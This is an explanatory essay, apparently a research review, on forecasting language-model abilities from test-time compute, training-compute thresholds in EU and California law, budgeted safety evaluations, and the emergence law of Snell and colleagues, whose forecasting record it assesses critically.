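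As Snell and colleagues expected, better methods have made test-time compute more useful. Their formula for training compute, 6ND, is now incomplete, because it covers only pretraining and models learn to reason at length through further training. According to reports Ord cites, xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining it, so the formula would miss about half of the model's training compute.

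Reasoning models soon solved much harder problems than those in the PaLM 2 experiments. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, under competition-like conditions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this matches the performance of a human gold medallist.

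Such results don't show how much of the performance came from test-time compute. To measure that, researchers would have to run the same model on the same problems with different amounts of test-time compute, or compare it with a larger model at equal total compute. The Olympiad systems were specialised for mathematics, so better training and longer reasoning may both have contributed.

The Olympiad scores are still compatible with the PaLM 2 results because difficulty bins are relative to a model. A problem that is hopeless for one model may be of medium difficulty for a better-trained successor, which can then solve it by thinking longer.

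Longer runs bring diminishing returns for agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared four systems at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings like those in chess. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because the best of ten times as many attempts wins ten times out of eleven. All four systems improved over the whole range, but their rate of gain peaked early and then fell, eventually below that of independent attempts. From that point, starting fresh runs was more efficient than continuing old ones. Fresh runs bring back the problem of choosing among answers. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that long runs reached a plateau and that with parallel runs the models often failed to pick out the good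 result.

### Forecasts and laws based on training compute

Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate the compute used in training. That was reasonable while developers improved models mostly by scaling up training. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the compute for pretraining language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. Ord thinks growth has since slowed by an unknown amount. A forecast based on this trend alone would miss gains from longer thinking.

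Ord also cites Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, who estimated in 2023 that using ten times the inference compute was equivalent to using three to ten times the pretraining compute, though the gains often levelled off after a few tenfold increases. If pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase in inference compute would match roughly 8 to 17 months of pretraining progress. A forecaster could add that to the trend, but only for tasks where longer thinking helps and only until the gains level off.

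Growth in inference compute could delay AI's impact or bring it forward, depending on how developers use it. If they use it to answer users, Ord expects powerful systems to spread more slowly. When each task takes a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people. If developers instead use long reasoning to produce training data, and the loop that worked for Go also works for language, progress could speed up inside companies before outsiders notice.

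Laws that rely on training compute have a related problem. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and a California law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs that reaches the level of a 10²⁷ model by using 10,000 times more inference compute. This is possible under Epoch AI's estimate but optimistic. At the lower end of the range, four tenfold increases in inference compute are equivalent to only 81 times more training compute. That would put the model at the level of one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. The gains could also plateau before that point.

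The risk is greatest from someone with only a few important tasks. A commercial service can't afford thousands of attempts at every question, but a criminal looking for one way into a computer network may be able to afford them. Ord therefore argues that scaling up inference makes stolen model weights less valuable to a business competitor but can make them more dangerous if such an attacker has them.

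Ord wants to keep the thresholds because the most capable systems will probably still be those trained with a lot of compute. One possible amendment is a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would complicate the rule. Another is to classify models by what they can do with a large inference budget, which the European law allows regulators to do but the Californian one does not. Neither amendment would reveal much about a model that a company uses only internally, because the European duties begin when the model reaches the market. For such models, Ord favors requiring companies to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their plans for improving them.

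### Safety tests with a fixed budget

Testers who measure capabilities directly also face this problem, because they have to choose a budget. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, gave agents a range of token budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and other fields. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of the institute's short cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

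A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. This distorts a popular measure of progress called the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it with a given probability. AISI estimated the leading models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks, at an 80 percent chance of success, to be about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

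Progress also looked faster with the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gained more from extra tokens. Forecasters who extend a trend from fixed-budget tests may therefore underestimate both the current horizon and its growth. Comparing an old model's score at a small budget with a new model's score at a large one overstates progress, because part of the difference comes from the budget.

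Extra compute did not help on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent could check its own work, such as by running code or trying an attack. This fits the mathematics experiments, where verifiers were important. Cybersecurity also allows such checks, so low-budget tests are particularly likely to miss dangerous abilities there.

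AISI now tests leading models at several compute budgets. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the institute treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Its researchers are also looking for the smallest budget at which a test becomes informative, and for ways to predict the results of high-compute runs from low-compute ones.

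## Predicting new abilities by finetuning weaker models

Longer thinking helps mostly with tasks that a model can already do some of the time, but forecasters also want to know about tasks that no current model can do. On some of these tasks, models guess at random until they reach a certain pretraining loss, and then scores rise above chance. Researchers call this rise emergence, and the loss at which it happens the point of emergence. Extrapolating from models that haven't reached that point misses the rise, because their scores form a flat line.

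In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues tried to forecast that point using only models that had not yet reached it. On safety, they mainly argue that policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous abilities, such as deception or writing malicious software. Companies' and investors' plans also depend on what future models can do. Developers have a more immediate use for such forecasts, because they often choose training data by testing small models. As *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes, scores on some benchmarks rise above chance only at large compute budgets, so small models' scores on them reveal little about which data is better.

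### Whether the jumps are real

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergence comes from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if ten tokens in a row are right. If the model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 percent. The all-or-nothing score seems to jump even though the probability per token rises steadily.

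Snell and his co-authors answered with results from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday situations). They measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer. This measure is continuous, but it too stayed flat and then rose. They also point out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, as with code, where a program that almost runs is of little use.

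The reply shows that the choice of metric doesn't explain every case, although it rests on only two benchmarks. It also shows that "emergence" here means something fairly modest, because scores on these tests rise gradually once they start to improve. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) argues that the word should mean more than this. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour, and a rising test score doesn't prove that this has happened. Forecasters can leave this question open, since their practical problem is to find the point where scores start to rise.

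### The emergence law

The method relies on a pattern that Snell and colleagues found in OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its developers released checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining. Finetuning a checkpoint on a task made the ability emerge in weaker models, and more finetuning data made it emerge in even weaker ones. With the most data, according to Snell's thesis, models began to succeed after less than a ninetieth of the pretraining compute they would have needed with few-shot prompting.

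Models of different sizes performed about equally well once they had the same pretraining loss, both before and after finetuning. The researchers could therefore use loss as their measure of a model's strength, and they could use checkpoints from one training run in place of many separate models. They describe performance on a task as

Perf = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the point of emergence and B is the score at chance level. While L is above E, the score stays at B. Once L falls below E, the score rises by A for each further nat. The emergence law then describes how E depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

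E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

The researchers fit the constants k, α and C to measurements and use the natural logarithm. To make a forecast, they reduce D to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt, usually about five.

In a hypothetical case with k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.8, models finetuned on 1,000 examples start to improve at a loss of 2.49, and those finetuned on 100 examples start at 2.26. With D = 5, the formula puts this point at 1.96. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.1 could observe the first two points and forecast the third before any of its models reached it.

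The researchers couldn't observe E directly, so they put E(D) into the formula for performance and fitted all the constants at once to the scores of many finetuned checkpoints. They gave more weight to the smallest data sets, often a few hundred examples, because these are closest to the few-shot case. They could also include the weak models' few-shot scores, which show that emergence hasn't happened yet. Finetuning also teaches a model trivial things, such as which answer is most common, so they added a constant to account for the higher floor this creates.

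Collecting the data takes many finetuning runs. For MMLU, the researchers finetuned each of six checkpoints on the full data set and on two random samples at each of six smaller sizes, for a total of 78 runs. The same procedure took 189 runs for CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical.

### How well the forecasts did

The researchers fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints alone, then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where emergence actually happened. They called a forecast successful if it was within 0.1 nats of the true point. To see how early they could forecast emergence, they removed the latest checkpoints step by step and repeated the fit. They measured the forecast's lead as the compute of the first model to show the ability divided by the compute of the strongest model used in the forecast.

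| Task | Error with all the 3B checkpoints (nats) | Longest lead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

All four forecasts succeeded, but the threshold for success is looser than it looks. In Meta's LLaMA 2 series, the 34-billion-parameter model has a loss 0.1 nats lower than the 13-billion-parameter model and took about 2.6 times as much compute to train. If OpenLLaMA's losses fall at a similar rate, a forecast could be off by a factor of about 2.6 in compute and still count as a success.

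The lead for GSM8K also depends on which successful forecasts count. The forecast failed when the researchers removed three checkpoints, with an error of 0.110 nats, but succeeded when they removed a fourth. They attributed the failure to noise, which is plausible for such a narrow miss, and counted the success with four removed, which used checkpoints trained on at most 210 billion tokens. The last success before the failure used checkpoints trained on up to 629 billion. If only the unbroken run of successes counted, the lead would shrink from 3.9 times to about 1.3.

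Other forecasts had much larger errors. On CommonsenseQA, removing only the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. Fitting the law to just one of the two random samples of finetuning data gave an error of 0.035 with one and 1.557 with the other. The stated uncertainty was also unreliable. On MMLU and CoLA, the true point fell outside the 90 percent interval even when the researchers used all the checkpoints.

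Snell and colleagues also tested whether their method could help developers choose pretraining data. The second version of OpenLLaMA has nearly the same design as the first but was trained on a different mixture of text. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they measured both versions on a common set of web pages. Using only the small models, they predicted that emergence on MMLU would occur at a loss of 2.311 nats for the second version and 2.254 for the first. The true values were 2.318 and 2.226. The predictions put the two versions in the right order, so a developer relying on them would have picked the better data. The test covered only one pair of data sets and one benchmark.

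### A forecast for difficult programming problems

All these tests predicted abilities that stronger models already had. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody could check at the time, about a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of them in a single try, and the smaller ones solved 0.04 percent. Finetuning again moved the point of emergence to weaker models, so this effect also holds for a harder task and larger models.

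The fitted law predicted few-shot emergence at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers used the relation between size and loss in the LLaMA 2 series to convert this loss to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. A different statistical method widened the range to between 225 and 830 billion. Trained on the same amount of text, a model with 325 billion parameters would take 4.6 times the compute of the largest LLaMA 2, slightly beyond the longest lead in the earlier tests.

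The forecast remains unverified. To check it, Meta would have to train a larger model on the LLaMA 2 data. Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, isn't a valid test because Meta trained it on different text, and far more of it.

### How much warning a forecast gives

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a fourfold lead in compute equals about ten months, and the 1.9-fold lead on CommonsenseQA equals about five. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval is four- to sixfold growth a year, so the fourfold lead equals between nine and twelve months.

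The warning could become longer if compute grows more slowly. Companies have increased compute partly by training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, a limit that frontier models may reach around 2027. Better data and training methods shorten the warning because they lower the loss without extra compute. An ability may also arrive early through reinforcement learning or longer thinking, which the emergence law doesn't account for.

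For comparison, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which describes predicting performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. At Epoch AI's rate of compute growth, that is a lead of more than four years. But the smaller models already did better than chance on the tasks OpenAI forecast, so OpenAI could extend an existing trend. Snell and colleagues accept that their own lead is much shorter and that high-stakes decisions may need a longer one.

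For dangerous abilities, the few-shot point may also be the wrong one to watch, because anyone who can finetune a model can bring out an ability much earlier, as the ninetyfold shift in the thesis shows. For models whose weights are public, testers would get a more relevant answer from the finetuning experiments without any extrapolation. But these experiments require hundreds of worked examples of the dangerous task.

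### Where the law may not apply

Snell and colleagues don't know why finetuning moves the point of emergence. On MMLU, adding examples to the prompt didn't meaningfully move it, and neither did prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial prompt without changing the model's parameters. Changing the parameters did move it, even with LoRA, a common finetuning method that allows only a small change. Finetuning might speed up a change that pretraining would eventually have caused, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. Without knowing which, a forecaster can't predict where the regularity will stop holding.

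The law also assumes that loss is a good measure of ability, and later work partly supports this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if their architectures differ, as long as their pretraining data is the same. This eases one of Snell and colleagues' worries, since they had tested only transformers, the standard design. The condition about data is harder to meet because developers keep changing their data. Abilities emerged at different losses in the two versions of OpenLLaMA, even when loss was measured on the same text. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between loss on ordinary web text and how 18 reasoning models from six families ranked on hard benchmarks. An emergence law fitted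 to one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next.

Pretraining text that resembles the test would probably act like finetuning data and make the ability emerge earlier, so a model could pass the forecast point early without being stronger in general. Tasks that combine many skills are a further problem. In the imitation study, broad finetuning did little for general ability, and an agent's work may be too varied for a few hundred examples to shift the point of emergence at all. APPS is harder than the other benchmarks but is still a single kind of task.

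Snell's later thesis makes a narrower claim than the paper. Its chapter on finetuning still reports the shift as evidence that a little training can give a weak model a new ability, but it doesn't present the emergence law or its forecasts.

### Other ways to forecast abilities

A model may score zero on a task only because the test is too coarse to detect rare successes. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had models answer a question repeatedly, up to 100,000 times, until one or two answers were correct, then divided the number of correct answers by the number of attempts to get the success rate. On some tasks, small models succeeded about once in 100,000 tries, and this rate improved steadily with model size. Using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the researchers predicted the programming score of a 2.4-billion-parameter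 model to within 0.05 percent.

This approach works only if random guessing almost never succeeds. On a question with four options, guessing is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. The approach therefore suits APPS, where LLaMA 2's success rates of 0.04 and 0.16 percent might already be part of a trend, but not MMLU or CommonsenseQA, though finetuning still gives a signal there.

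Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto trained no models for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 public models on eight standard benchmarks and found that three underlying factors explained about 97 percent of the variation. They used these factors to predict performance on other tasks. On four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, performance followed a smooth S-shaped curve. It had seemed to jump partly because the earlier researchers had tested too few models to see the curve.

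Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. They also published forecasts in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1, with good results. This is stronger evidence than Snell and colleagues have, because Ruan and colleagues made their forecasts before the newer models appeared. However, their method addresses an easier problem, because it needs some models that already score slightly above chance. It also doesn't account for test questions that may have leaked into the training data.

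Patel and colleagues looked for progress that doesn't show up in test scores. They gave a model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each token, on the theory that a model may recognise the right steps before it can produce them. They used the first part of one model's pretraining to forecast its accuracy on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 from compute. The new measure gave the most accurate forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, and they have not shown that it works across models of different sizes.

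Forecasts of this kind often fail. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. The emergence law's success on four benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a fifth.

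Chance may limit all these methods. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes training many small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. When tested on adding longer numbers than those in training, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a jump only because the larger one was in the better group. Snell and colleagues had only one training run for each size of OpenLLaMA, so they couldn't measure how much the true point of emergence varies from run to run. If it varies a lot, a forecaster can at best give the probability that a model of a certain size will have the ability.

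Research on models' internal workings suggests where the randomness comes from. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly when a model learned certain attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on, and the timing differed from seed to seed.

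If an ability depends on a known internal pattern, a developer can watch for that pattern during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with 30 small models that shared one configuration. The ability was induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a component that attends to the previous token, and the time at which this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability. The warning typically came about 15 percent of the training run in advance. Howe also blocked the ability in ten runs on an artificial language where the component was useful for other reasons. The component gave a false alarm in all ten, and only a more complete set of signs avoided this. For most abilities that worry policymakers, nobody yet knows which internal patterns to look for.
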